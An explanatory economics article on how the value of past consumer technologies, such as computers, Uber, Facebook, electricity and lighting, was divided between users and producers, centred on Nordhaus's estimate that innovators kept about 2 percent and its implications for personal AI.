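# Who gained from past consumer technologies: the split between mass-market users and producers, and what it suggests for personal AI

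## What economic surplus is and how its division is measured

When a new consumer technology spreads, both its users and the companies that supply it gain. Economists have long asked how much goes to each side. One popular answer, given most often about software and internet platforms, is that ordinary users took most of the value of past inventions and the companies kept little, even where founders and shareholders grew very rich. The resulting forecast for personal AI is that if assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude repeat the pattern, households will get most of the benefit, whatever the companies are worth on the stock market. Both the claim and the forecast rest on measurements that require a few definitions to understand.

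Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its buyers or users beyond what they pay for it. The French engineer Jules Dupuit introduced the idea in 1844 and Alfred Marshall named it in 1890, according to *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016). Calculating it starts with willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to get a good. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a music service but pays $10 has a consumer surplus of $20 a month.

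Macmillan's *Consumer and Producer Surplus* defines consumer surplus as the buyer's willingness to pay minus the price, and producer surplus as the price minus the least the seller would accept. That minimum is the cost of supplying the good. When the two surpluses are added, the price cancels out, so total surplus is the value of the good to the buyer minus the cost of supplying it. A change in price therefore moves money between buyers and sellers, and it changes the total only when it changes who buys.

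Revenue is usually larger than producer surplus because most companies pay much of it out again. If the music service pays $7 of the $10 to record labels and server operators, its producer surplus is $3. Part of that $3 has to cover the cost of developing the service and the normal return its investors could have earned elsewhere, so not all of it is a reward for inventing something. Profit above the normal return on the money and risk put into an innovation is called Schumpeterian profit, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The fraction of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps is called its appropriability.

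### One market, four prices

Suppose demand for a new app follows p = 100 − q, where p is the price in dollars and q is the number of people who buy at that price. The user who values it most would pay $99, the fiftieth $50, and the hundredth nothing. Supplying one more copy costs nothing.

At a price of zero everyone uses the app, and users' surplus is the whole triangle under the demand line, ½ × 100 × 100 = $5,000. A monopolist that has to charge everyone the same price collects (100 − q) × q from q users. This is largest at q = 50, so it charges $50 and earns $2,500. The fifty buyers, who would have paid from $50 to $100, keep a surplus of ½ × 50 × 50 = $1,250. The remaining $1,250 is the deadweight loss, which nobody receives because the other fifty people go without an app that they would have found useful and that would have cost nothing to give them.

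The result changes if the monopolist can charge each person a different price. As Macmillan's *Figure 10.2 Perfect (First-Degree) Price Discrimination* illustrates, a firm that can identify each customer's demand will charge each one their WTP and take the entire surplus. All hundred people get the app and no surplus is lost, but users are no better off than they would be without it. Firms seldom manage this because they would need to know what each buyer would pay and prevent people who bought at a low price from reselling to the others. Oregon State University's *Should Public Universities Charge Everyone the Same Price?* describes both obstacles. The fourth row below adds a rival whose entry pushes the price down to $10.

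| Pricing | Users gain | Firms gain | Nobody gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to all | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Monopolist, one price of $50 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Monopolist, a separate price for each person | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Competition, one price of $10 | 4,050 | 900 | 50 |

Even a monopolist that charges one price leaves users some surplus, because users value the app differently. If all hundred people valued it at exactly $50, a single price of $50 would take all the surplus, and the monopolist would need no personal data. How much a single price leaves to users therefore depends on the shape of demand. The one-third in this example (1,250 of the 3,750 that users and the producer receive together) comes from assuming that demand is a straight line.

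Suppose each copy now costs $40 to supply. The monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $70, and thirty people buy. Revenue is $2,100 and supply costs are $1,200, so producer surplus is $900, while consumer surplus is $450. If the app cost $800 to develop and investors normally earn 10 percent, the first $880 of producer surplus repays them with that return, and the remaining $20 is Schumpeterian profit.

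### Three ways to measure what users gain

Company accounts contain revenue and costs. No account contains what users would have paid, so economists have to infer it.

The most direct way to measure consumer surplus is to estimate the demand curve from purchases and add up the area between the curve and the price. This is difficult because a seller's records usually show only one price and one quantity at a time, and when the price does change, demand has often changed too. For example, umbrellas may cost more when it rains, and people still buy more of them. Even a good estimate of how buyers react to a small price change covers only prices near the current one, whereas consumer surplus depends on what people would do at much higher prices.

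The ride-hailing company Uber offered a way around the problem. When cars were scarce, its software multiplied the fare by a "surge" factor, which it calculated to many decimal places and then rounded for display. A rider saw a fare 1.2 times the normal one if the software computed 1.249, and 1.3 times if it computed 1.251. Market conditions were practically the same in both cases, so once Cohen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Uber, had allowed for differences in waiting time, any difference in how many riders requested a car reflected the price. They repeated the comparison at each step of the surge scale, using nearly 50 million occasions in early 2015 when someone in one of four American cities opened the app. Most of their estimates imply that a 10 percent higher fare cut requests by 4 to 6 percent.

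The top of the demand curve is hard to estimate even with data like these. If a 10 percent price rise cut purchases by 5 percent at every price, the area under the curve would be infinite, so researchers have to choose where demand stops. In *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers*, Greenwood and Kopecky altered the standard model of consumer preferences so that nobody buys a computer at a high enough price, which keeps the surplus finite. Estimates also depend on how long consumers have to adjust. The Uber estimate comes from price changes that lasted minutes, and Cohen and colleagues liken it to what riders would lose if the service broke down for a day. Riders with a year to adjust might find other ways to travel, and would then lose less per day.

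A second method uses quality-adjusted prices, which account for improvements in a good. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice the work, its quality-adjusted price has halved. Buyers' gain follows from the price fall and the amount they buy. Suppose the price in the app market drops from $60 to $50, which raises the number of buyers from forty to fifty. The forty original buyers save $10 each, so the total gain is at least $400. The ten new buyers gain at most $10 each, so the total is at most $500. If demand is a straight line, the gain is exactly the midpoint, $450.

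Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, applied both approaches to the same American government data. He calculated surplus in four ways, including ordinary demand curves and index numbers, and all four gave a net gain from spending on information technology in 1987 of roughly $50 billion to $70 billion. This agreement suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but any error in the official figures would affect all four results. A price index also leaves out what the earliest buyers gained when a product first appeared, because it only measures price changes after the first recorded price.

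Neither method works well for a service that has no price, such as a search engine. Some researchers instead ask people to choose whether to give up a service for a certain period in exchange for money, as Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni do in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. Others run auctions. In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) had each participant name the smallest payment for which they would close their Facebook account. The lowest bidder closed it and received the second-lowest bid. An honest bid is the best strategy because a winner's own bid does not set the payment. Someone who bids too high may lose a deal they would have liked, and someone who bids too low may be committed to one they regret.

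### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

The auctions measured willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give up a good they already have. In simple theory WTA and WTP should be about equal, but in practice WTA is nearly always higher, and the gap can be enormous for free online services. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a pilot survey in which the median answer for a month of Facebook was $1 among people asked what they would pay and $59 among people asked what they would accept to give it up.

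The gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) appears for many goods besides social media, and in experiments as well as surveys. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates and coffee mugs to nuclear waste sites. The ratio of mean WTA to mean WTP averaged about seven, with a median of 2.6. Experiments with real money produced ratios about as large as hypothetical questions did, and methods designed to reward honest answers produced larger ones. The ratio was smallest for things close to money, larger for ordinary private goods, and largest for things people do not normally buy, such as public goods and safety. A free digital service that people are used to is arguably closer to this last group.

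The gap between WTA and WTP exists partly because budgets limit what people can pay but not what they can ask for, which matters most for goods without close substitutes. The best-known psychological explanation is loss aversion, the idea that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. In the simplest model, if losses weigh λ times as much as gains, a good worth G to its owner has a WTA of λG and a WTP of G/λ, so the ratio between them is λ². The median ratio of 2.6 would require a λ of about 1.6, which is plausible.

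If loss aversion explained the gap between WTA and WTP, more loss-averse people should show larger gaps, but Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found little sign of this. They surveyed representative samples totalling 4,000 American adults, who bought and sold lottery tickets for real money and also made choices that revealed their loss aversion. The gap appeared in every sample but was unrelated to loss aversion, and a person's WTA barely predicted the same person's WTP. One alternative explanation that fits their data is caution, because people unsure what a thing is worth will not sell below the top of their estimated range or buy above the bottom of it. Results for lottery tickets may not apply to phone apps, and Chapman and colleagues cite a German study by Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann that did link the gap to loss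 aversion for a physical object. Still, if the two measures are barely correlated, no fixed discount will turn a WTA figure into a WTP figure.

Sunstein distrusts both numbers. People who refuse to pay for something that was always free may be protesting the fee, which pushes WTP down. People who name a price for giving it up may not think about what else the money could buy, which pushes WTA up. WTA also measures what one person would lose if everyone else kept the service, and being the only one without it can be worse than nobody having it.

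The choice between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) greatly affects who appears to gain. WTP is the most a company could charge, so a low WTP leaves little for the company to capture by raising its price. WTA is closer to the loss users would feel if the service vanished. Users' share of the gains will nearly always look larger when company profits are compared with a surplus based on WTA rather than WTP.

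### Three ratios that pass for one

Writers on this subject often quote a single number for "the users' share". It may be any of three.

One measure is consumer surplus as a share of total surplus, the division most people have in mind. In the app market with costs, users keep 450 of 1,350, or a third.

Another measure is consumer surplus divided by company revenue. In the same market it is 450 over 2,100, or 21 percent. This ratio is not a share, so it can exceed one. Cohen and colleagues estimate that UberX riders received $1.57 of surplus for each dollar they spent at normal fares, and that this surplus was more than six times Uber's own revenue. The first figure divides the surplus by the whole fare, most of which went to drivers, and the second divides it by the quarter of the fare that they assume Uber kept. For a free service, the ratio is of little use for measuring the split, because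 the revenue comes from advertisers.

The last measure is the innovator's share of the social return, which is Schumpeterian profit divided by everything society gains from the innovation. For the app, it is 20 out of the 470 that remains after all costs, including the normal return to investors, or about 4 percent. The economist William Nordhaus's widely quoted estimate of roughly 2 percent for the American economy is a measure of this kind. The app's maker is a monopolist that takes two-thirds of total surplus, yet its innovator's share is still 4 percent. A low innovator's share is therefore compatible with high prices and with users getting the smaller part of the surplus.

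A comparison can also mix values that cover different periods. Corrigan and colleagues compared a value to users of more than $1,000 a year with Facebook's stock market value of almost $250 per user, and took this as further support for the view that users receive the vast majority of the benefits of inventions. But a stock market value is an estimate of all future profits, while the value to users covers one year. Facebook's 2017 profit was about $9 for each of its 2.2 billion users worldwide. The gap between annual values is therefore wider than the one they reported, though it still compares American bids with worldwide profits and depends on WTA.

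### Whose gains the totals contain

A total does not show how the gain is spread among users. Suppose a free service has ten users, nine of whom value it at $10 a year and one at $910. The mean is $100 and the median, the value for the person in the middle, is $10. Multiplying the mean by the number of users gives the correct total, but a typical user does not gain $100. Real data can also be lopsided. In the largest sample in the Facebook auctions, the mean bid was $1,921 for a year and the median was $100. The median rises only to $200 if people who refused to bid or asked for more than $50,000 are counted in the top half. Measuring the gain to mass-market users, meaning ordinary households that use a product in its widely adopted form, therefore requires the median as well as the mean.

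In economics a "consumer" can be whoever buys the product, and for much of the history of computing that was a company rather than a household. Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, found a very large gain from mainframe computers that their manufacturers did not capture, which he inferred from the demand of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Brynjolfsson's estimate for 1987, about three times what the producers of the equipment received, also covers technology that businesses bought. Such gains may reach households later, through cheaper or better banking, if competition forces the banks to pass them on. Otherwise they stay with the banks' shareholders or staff. Hitt and Brynjolfsson, in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, argue that productivity, value to consumers and business performance are separate questions, and that the results on information technology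 depend heavily on which one a researcher asks. A finding that computer makers kept little of the value of computers is evidence that others received it, but showing that ordinary households did takes further evidence.

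## The US economy from 1948 to 2001: Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2 percent

The evidence people cite most often for the claim that innovators keep little is Nordhaus's (2004) *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, which covers the whole US business sector outside farming from 1948 to 2001 rather than any particular product. It examined how much profits rose when productivity grew faster. They rose only slightly, and from this Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations, counting only profit above the normal return.

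### The model

The model starts with an industry where any firm can make a good at cost C0 and competition holds the price at that cost. One firm then finds a way to make it for C1. The innovator can keep a fraction α of the saving, so it sets the price at

P1 = C1 + α(C0 − C1).

Suppose the good used to cost $100 to make and now costs $90. If α is 7 percent, the new price is $90.70, so buyers save $9.30 on each unit and the innovator earns 70 cents. An unbreakable patent might raise α to nearly 100 percent. For an advance that anyone may use, such as a better weather forecast, α is zero.

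The innovator's advantage shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the idea and better products arrive. In the model, the innovator's fraction therefore declines at a constant rate λ, so that after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). If λ is 20 percent a year, the 70 cents becomes 31 cents after four years and 9 cents after ten, and buyers get the difference through a lower price.

In a whole economy, firms earn fresh profits on recent innovations and dwindling profits on old ones. If productivity grows at a steady rate h, costs fall at rate h. An innovation made θ years ago cut costs by h times the cost level of that time, which was e^(hθ) times today's, and the innovator still holds αe^(−λθ) of the saving. Adding this up over all past years gives the profit margin from innovation, as a fraction of cost:

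μ = αh / (λ − h).

With α at 7 percent and λ at 20 percent, productivity growth of 1 percent a year gives a profit margin of 0.37 percent of costs, and growth of 2 percent gives 0.78 percent. Doubling productivity growth slightly more than doubles the margin, but it stays below 1 percent.

### Estimating what innovators kept

Nobody can observe μ directly, because company profits mix the reward for innovation with the ordinary return on buildings and machines. Nordhaus used a broader margin from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is all income from property divided by total costs. He regressed it on the growth of multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain. The ordinary return goes into the constant term of the regression. The slope measures how much more owners earn when productivity grows faster, and α can be calculated from the slope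 once λ is known.

Nordhaus ran the regression eight ways, using yearly figures or ten-year averages, a straight line or the curved formula above, and levels or changes. His estimates of α were between 5.9 and 7.8 percent with yearly figures and between 9.1 and 10.4 percent with ten-year averages. Replacing multifactor productivity with output per hour gave similar results. His central figure is 7 percent.

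Nordhaus had to assume a value for the decay rate, λ, because estimating it from the same data gave negative rates and very different values of α. This was probably because profits and productivity both rise in booms and fall in recessions for reasons unrelated to invention. He settled on 20 percent a year, which fits the rate at which owners let their patents lapse.

The last step is to convert a first-year share into a share of the innovation's whole value. Suppose an innovation is worth $1 to society in its first year, and that this benefit grows with the economy at g = 3 percent a year and lasts forever. Discounted at r = 10 percent a year, the stream is worth 1/(r − g), or $14.29 today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and also decays at 20 percent a year, so it is worth α/(r + λ − g), or 26 cents. The innovator's share is therefore

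α(r − g) / (r + λ − g) = 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27 = 1.8 percent.

The paper lists these four parameters and the result, 2.2 percent, but doesn't give a formula. The gap may come from rounding α, because all eight estimates average 8.3 percent, which gives 2.2 percent in the formula.

Under these assumptions, even an innovator that kept the entire saving in the first year would receive only 26 percent of the lifetime value. The innovator collects half of its profit in under three years, but half of the benefit to society arrives after the tenth year. The innovator's share therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, falling from 1.8 percent at a 10 percent rate to 0.6 percent at a 5 percent rate.

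The choice of λ matters less. In the table below, the middle two columns show averages of Nordhaus's eight estimates at each decay rate, and the last column applies the formula to the average α.

| Assumed decay per year (λ) | First-year share kept (α) | Schumpeterian profit as share of output | Share of lifetime value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.55% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
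| 30% | 12.9% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 0.59% | 2.6% |

The data are consistent with innovators keeping a large share briefly or a smaller share for longer, but they limit how much innovators as a group earn in a typical year. That amount hardly changes with λ, the rate at which innovators' profits erode, so the lifetime share stays low across the estimates. Nordhaus's range is 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

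Nordhaus's paper contains a small algebra error that has little effect on the result. The four straight-line regressions require the derivative of αh/(λ − h) with respect to h, which is αλ/(λ − h)². The paper has h in the numerator instead of λ, and the published estimates match neither version, since they equal the regression slope times λ. The correct expression lowers the straight-line estimates of α from 7.5–10.4 percent to 6.6–9.1 percent, in line with the curved ones. The average α becomes 7.7 percent and the lifetime share about 2.0 percent.

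A more serious doubt is that the regression detects only profits that move with productivity growth. If a company has earned the same high profit for decades from one old invention, that profit ends up in the constant term along with the ordinary return on capital, and the estimate of α is too low. The estimate also misses gains that a firm shares with its engineers through higher pay, because pay counts as a cost. Business cycles probably bias the estimate upward, since they make profits and productivity rise together even without innovation.

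By Nordhaus's estimate, Schumpeterian profit made up 3.8 percent of all corporate profits over the period and added 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital. An economist writing for Econlib (2004) was not surprised by the low estimate, because corporate profits were only 10 to 15 percent of GDP and much of that was an ordinary return on plant and equipment.

### The dot-com valuations

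The paper came out four years after the technology share boom ended, and Nordhaus used his estimate to ask whether the share prices had been justified. In his example, the "new economy" of computers, software and communications makes up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy. Its productivity growth jumps to 15 percent a year, which adds about $75 billion of social surplus annually. If entrepreneurs kept 90 percent of that surplus and rivals were slow to erode their profits, the companies would be worth $5.8 trillion more, close to the actual rise in their value between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 7 percent, the justified increase would be $410 billion.

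The paper gives the high-capture case as 90 percent in the main text but as half in a footnote to the same calculation. In the model, profit is proportional to α, so cutting α from 90 percent to 7 percent should reduce $5.8 trillion to about $450 billion, while cutting it from 50 percent should give about $810 billion. The published $410 billion fits 90 percent much better, and NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a short summary of the paper, also uses 90. Either way, investors would have had to expect new companies to keep many times more than American innovators had kept since the war. Investors in AI companies now also have to judge how much of the value those companies will keep.

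He gave two other reasons to doubt that the new companies could keep so much. First, entry was easy, so imitators followed quickly. Toys "R" Us copied the online toy shop eToys, and both went bankrupt. Second, information is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. By 2004 Microsoft was giving an encyclopedia away online, whereas two decades earlier a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have had to hire scholars and editors and run a large publishing operation. The three industries that official statistics counted as the new economy lost a combined $8 billion in 2000 and kept losing money through 2002.

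In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) extended the estimate to major industries and again found that producers captured only a tiny fraction. He blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title, in which an alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to be rich, although gold will be as cheap as lead once others learn the trick. The share that producers keep varies widely, however. Nordhaus wrote in the 2004 paper that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of their products while their patents last. In farming, productivity grew very fast without making either farmers or the makers of farm equipment especially profitable.

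Nordhaus's data also ended early in the history of internet companies. Google went public in 2004, and Facebook started that year. Nordhaus was right that most dot-com companies could not keep the value they created, but his data could not show whether a few survivors would.

### Does the other 98 percent go to consumers?

Free-market supporters took up the estimate at once. The Cafe Hayek blog post *What a Bargain!* (2004) presented it as a price of $2.20 for every $100 of welfare that society gets from innovation. After Nordhaus won the Nobel prize in 2018, a writer for the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) credited consumers with the remaining 97.8 percent. Scaling up Jeff Bezos's fortune on that basis, the writer concluded that Amazon's founder had made other people nearly $6.5 trillion better off, or about $840 for each person alive. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*,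 the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023) wrote that creators of technology capture about 2 percent of its value and that innovation is therefore "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". He contrasted the one company that makes a technology with the millions or billions of people who use it.

They had some reason for this, since the abstract of the 2004 paper says that most of the benefits pass to consumers. But Nordhaus did not measure what consumers gained. The 98 percent is what remains after subtracting Schumpeterian profit, and several groups share it.

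Investors also earn a normal return on their money, which Schumpeterian profit leaves out. The $2.20 is therefore a premium on top of the cost of innovating.

Other businesses also receive part of the gains that innovators don't keep, as the banks that bought mainframe computers did. The productivity figures cover all business output, including machines and software that households never buy. The economist writing for Econlib was more careful than most later users of the number, because he said that the rest went to "consumers and other producers".

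The part of the gains that reaches consumers could go to very different households. A price fall is worth the most in dollars to the households that spend the most on the good, and an economy-wide profit margin doesn't show which households those are.

Inventions cross national borders, which biases the estimate in both directions. It leaves out the productivity gains that American inventions produce abroad, which overstates the innovators' share. It also includes American productivity gains from foreign inventions, which don't add to American profits, and this understates the share. Nordhaus thought it hard to say which error was larger.

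Users may have gained more than the figure implies, because official price indexes miss part of the improvement in products and output statistics barely count free services. If productivity grew much faster than the statistics show and profits were as recorded, the innovators' share was below 2 percent. However, the data end in 2001, and several economists have since found that US markups have risen since about 1980, which could mean that firms now keep more.

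Scaling up the Bezos fortune fails for a different reason. The 2 percent is an average over all productivity growth, including advances from public research that nobody tried to sell and ideas whose inventors went broke. People become billionaires partly by keeping an unusually large share of what they create, so multiplying a great fortune by 45 will usually overstate what everyone else received. Bezos also owned only part of Amazon, and its other shareholders' gains count as producer gains too.

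### Studies of single innovations

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his students instead followed 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine improvements, and added up who gained from each (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1977, *Social and Private Rates of Return from Industrial Innovations*). Where firms bought the new product, the researchers interviewed executives at both the selling and buying companies and studied company records to find out how much it had lowered the price of what the buyers made. For a new metal used in household appliances, for example, the benefit to society was what appliance buyers saved plus the innovator's profit. The team then added imitators' profits and subtracted the profits that older products would have earned. The costs included a share of the innovator's failed projects and other firms' research on the same problem.

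Mansfield and his colleagues expressed their results as rates of return, meaning the interest rate at which an investment's costs and benefits balance. Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the median return was 56 percent a year to society and 25 percent to the innovator. The National Science Foundation paid two consulting firms to repeat the exercise on about 20 innovations each. Nathan Associates found returns of 70 percent for society and 36 percent for the innovator, and Foster Associates found 99 percent and 24 percent.

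Like Nordhaus's estimate, these studies show society gaining more than the innovator, but they imply a much larger share for the innovator. If every investment paid the same amount each year forever, returns of 25 percent to the innovator and 56 percent to society would mean that the innovator kept 45 percent of the yearly benefit. The same calculation gives 51 percent for Nathan's sample and 24 percent for Foster's. Subtracting a normal return of 10 percent from both returns, to get closer to Schumpeterian profit, still leaves innovators with between 16 and 43 percent. These estimates are rough, because real benefits do not arrive evenly and the medians for society and for innovators may come from different innovations, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them down to 2 percent.

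The time span explains only a small part of the gap. Mansfield and his students stopped counting benefits in 1973, or in 1980 for the newest products, whereas Nordhaus counted them indefinitely. If society's benefits and the innovator's profits both stopped after ten years, the innovator's share under the formula above would be 3.4 percent instead of 1.8.

Most of the difference must come from what each method counts as an innovation's value. The case studies valued one product in the market where it was sold. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, noted that none of the 17 innovations had led directly to innovations in other industries, so he did not have to decide how to count such effects. Nordhaus divided by all the productivity growth that labor and capital did not explain, including growth from companies' products, university laboratories and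 better ways of organizing warehouses. A company can therefore keep a third of what its own product is worth while companies in general keep 2 percent of the value of technical progress. The case studies are a better guide to questions about one company and its customers, although they are old and cover fewer than 60 innovations.

Gains that an innovator fails to keep can go to competitors instead of consumers. According to Mansfield, three of the four new production processes in the sample had no apparent effect on the price of the product. They lowered costs, which raised the innovator's profits and then, once rivals had copied them at little expense, the rivals' profits as well.

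Mansfield's team chose the sample at random from the recent innovations of firms willing to cooperate. Many of these innovations had earned their makers little or lost them money, but the returns to society were high for those too. The gap between the return to society and the return to the innovator was wider for more important innovations and for those that rivals could copy cheaply. Those two factors explained about two-thirds of the variation in the gap among the new products, though the test covered only about 20 innovations.

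λ is meant to capture the cost of copying, and Mansfield had data on it. For 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, imitating the product legally cost on average about 65 percent as much as developing it and took about 70 percent as long. Rivals had imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. At a decay rate of 20 percent a year, an innovator loses 55 percent of its initial share over the same four years, so that rate looks reasonable for industrial goods of that period. Firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 percent, but by about 30 percent for prescription drugs, which helps explain why drug companies keep more of the gains from their innovations than most companies do.

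### What society gets for a dollar of research

Later economists have mostly estimated the return to society on research spending, without dividing it between innovators and users. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, asked what would happen if the United States skipped one year of research and then carried on as before. The country would save the 2.7 percent of national income that it spends on research and development, but each later advance would arrive a year late, leaving Americans 1.8 percent poorer in every following year than they would otherwise have been. At a 5 percent discount rate, the present value of that loss is 36 percent of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

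The calculation assumes that research produces all long-run growth in income per person, which is generous, so Jones and Summers also tried less favorable assumptions. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90 per dollar. If new ideas are useful only once firms have bought the machines that embody them, and the cost of those machines is included, the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. Allowing for quality improvements that price indexes miss raises it to as much as $25. Their conservative estimate is about $5.

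These figures give an estimate of the normal return that Nordhaus's 2 percent leaves out. If the people who paid for the research only broke even, they would get back $1 of every $13.30 of benefit, or 7.5 percent. Under the conservative estimate, they would get back $1 of every $5, or 20 percent. Governments pay for some of that research and do not sell the results, so the private share would be somewhat lower, before adding Schumpeterian profit.

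Evidence from companies puts the private share even higher. Jones and Summers cite a study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, who used changes in federal and state tax breaks to isolate the effect of extra research spending. They found a return of 21 percent for the firm doing the research and 55 percent for society, after allowing for the sales that firms take from one another. These figures are close to the 25 and 56 percent that Mansfield found decades earlier using a different method.

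## Electricity, cars and broadcast television

Economy-wide averages and studies of industrial products don't show who gained from a particular household technology. Three of the most important, electricity, cars and television, reached ordinary homes in different ways. Most American households bought electricity from a local monopoly whose prices the government regulated. They bought cars from an industry that started with hundreds of competing makers. Television programs were free to watch because advertisers paid for them.

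### What electricity was worth

Greenwood and Kopecky built a model of demand for personal computers and valued the computers at 2 to 3 percent of consumer spending. They applied the same model to electricity and estimated that its invention and later fall in price were worth 92 percent of American personal consumption spending in 2006.

The 92 percent is a compensating variation. It is the amount of money that people with electricity at 2006 prices could lose before they were as badly off as they would be with their full income and no electricity. By this estimate, a household that spends $50,000 a year would be as well off spending $4,000 with electricity as spending the full $50,000 without it. The measure is a form of willingness to pay, so it can never exceed a household's income.

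The other standard measure, equivalent variation, is a form of willingness to accept. It is the extra income that would make a household without electricity as well off as one that has it. Greenwood and Kopecky found that no amount would be enough.

This result comes from the shape of their utility function, the formula that turns what people buy into a level of well-being. In a simplified version, well-being is −1/c − 1/(n + 0.1), where c is spending on everything else and n is the amount of electricity, at $1 a unit. All values are negative, and those closer to zero are better. A person with $10 does best by spending about half on electricity, which gives a well-being of −0.4. Without electricity, the second term is always −10. Extra income can only bring the first term closer to zero, so even a billionaire without electricity stays just below −10, and no equivalent variation exists. A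 person with $10 and no electricity has a well-being of −10.1. A person with electricity falls to that level when left with only 30 cents, so the compensating variation is 97 percent of income.

The 92 percent estimate relies on a part of the demand curve that nobody observed. The price data begin in 1929, when electricity already took 0.8 percent of consumer spending, half its 2006 share. The data include no year when the price was so high that households bought none, so the model had to extrapolate. The model closely fits actual purchases, but that is only weak evidence of how much people would have bought at far higher prices.

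Other methods give much smaller figures. Economist Jerry Hausman's shortcut treats the demand curve as a straight line, so the gain is half the good's share of spending divided by the price elasticity (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1 percent). With a share of 1.6 percent and an elasticity of 0.39, the gain is 2 percent of spending. The highest share and lowest elasticity that Greenwood and Kopecky considered raise it to 8 percent. A Törnqvist index, a standard way of averaging price changes, gives 23 percent. Hausman described his shortcut as a lower bound, and Greenwood and Kopecky argue that both methods are unreliable for a good that people can hardly replace. Their objection is reasonable, but the estimates still range from 2 to 92 percent.

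Much of the 92 percent is the joint value of electricity and the things that run on it. In the model, electricity and other goods are strong complements, because people want power mainly to run lamps, refrigerators and other appliances. Adding a separate value for television would therefore count some of the gain twice.

Greenwood and Kopecky didn't measure what producers gained. They assumed that the price of electricity equals the cost of making it, which sets suppliers' profits to zero. Suppliers' profits from households can't have exceeded what households spent on electricity, which was 1.6 percent of their budgets in 2006. Even if all of that had been profit, users would have kept 98 percent of the combined gain by the 92 percent estimate, or about 56 percent by Hausman's shortcut. Users' true share was higher in both cases, because suppliers had to pay for fuel, power stations and wires.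 This limit doesn't cover appliance makers, or the industry's first decades, when the companies that held the main patents may have kept more.

### The price of light

Light was one of the first household uses of electricity, and its price can be traced much further back. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, tracked the cost of light itself instead of the cost of candles, oil or bulbs. He measured light in lumen-hours. One lumen-hour is the light a one-lumen source gives off in an hour. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, and a typical modern bulb is almost 100 times brighter. A thousand lumen-hours is therefore about 77 hours of candlelight, or a little under an hour of light from the bulb.

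Nordhaus expressed the price as the working time needed to buy that much light, which avoids comparing currencies across centuries. Human Progress' *lighting costs near nothing now* lists his estimates:

| Period | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic, mostly gathering wood | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992, compact fluorescent bulb | under half a second |

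The labor price of light fell about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992. The first 25-fold drop came by 1900, before most homes had electricity, and was largely due to better fuels. On a radio program carried by WFDD, the hosts said that a day's labor in Babylonian times bought ten minutes of light, and Nordhaus said that kerosene raised this to about five hours. The labor price also falls when wages rise, so part of the drop reflects general economic growth rather than better lighting.

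Ordinary price indexes missed most of this gain because they tracked the price of goods rather than the price of light. Suppose a $1 candle gives 10 units of light and the $1 lamp that replaces it gives 100. An index that switches from candles to lamps records no price change, although a unit of light now costs 90 percent less. The error recurs each time a new technology replaces an old one, and Nordhaus estimated that traditional indexes overstated the rise in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Official figures for real wages rely on such indexes, so they may understate how much living standards improved. Light is an extreme case, and the correction for food or rent would be far smaller.

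*Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate history of lighting in Britain, finds that by 2000 the price of light had fallen to less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 level, while income per person had risen 15-fold. This implies that light became at least 45,000 times cheaper relative to income, which is close to Nordhaus's figure.

Light use per person in Britain rose 6,500-fold while the price of light fell several-thousandfold, so spending on light per person only about doubled. Since incomes rose 15-fold, the share of income spent on light fell to about a seventh of what it had been. Neither study measured what lamp makers or fuel companies earned, but sellers whose share of people's income shrank that much cannot have kept much of the gain from the fall in price.

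### Cars: falling prices and the shakeout

In 1906, average annual income per person in the United States was $336. Every new car cost more than that, and the average model cost nearly ten times as much. By 1940, average income was $754, enough to buy any of 59 models. Raff and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, measured how much of the change came from lower prices and how much from better cars.

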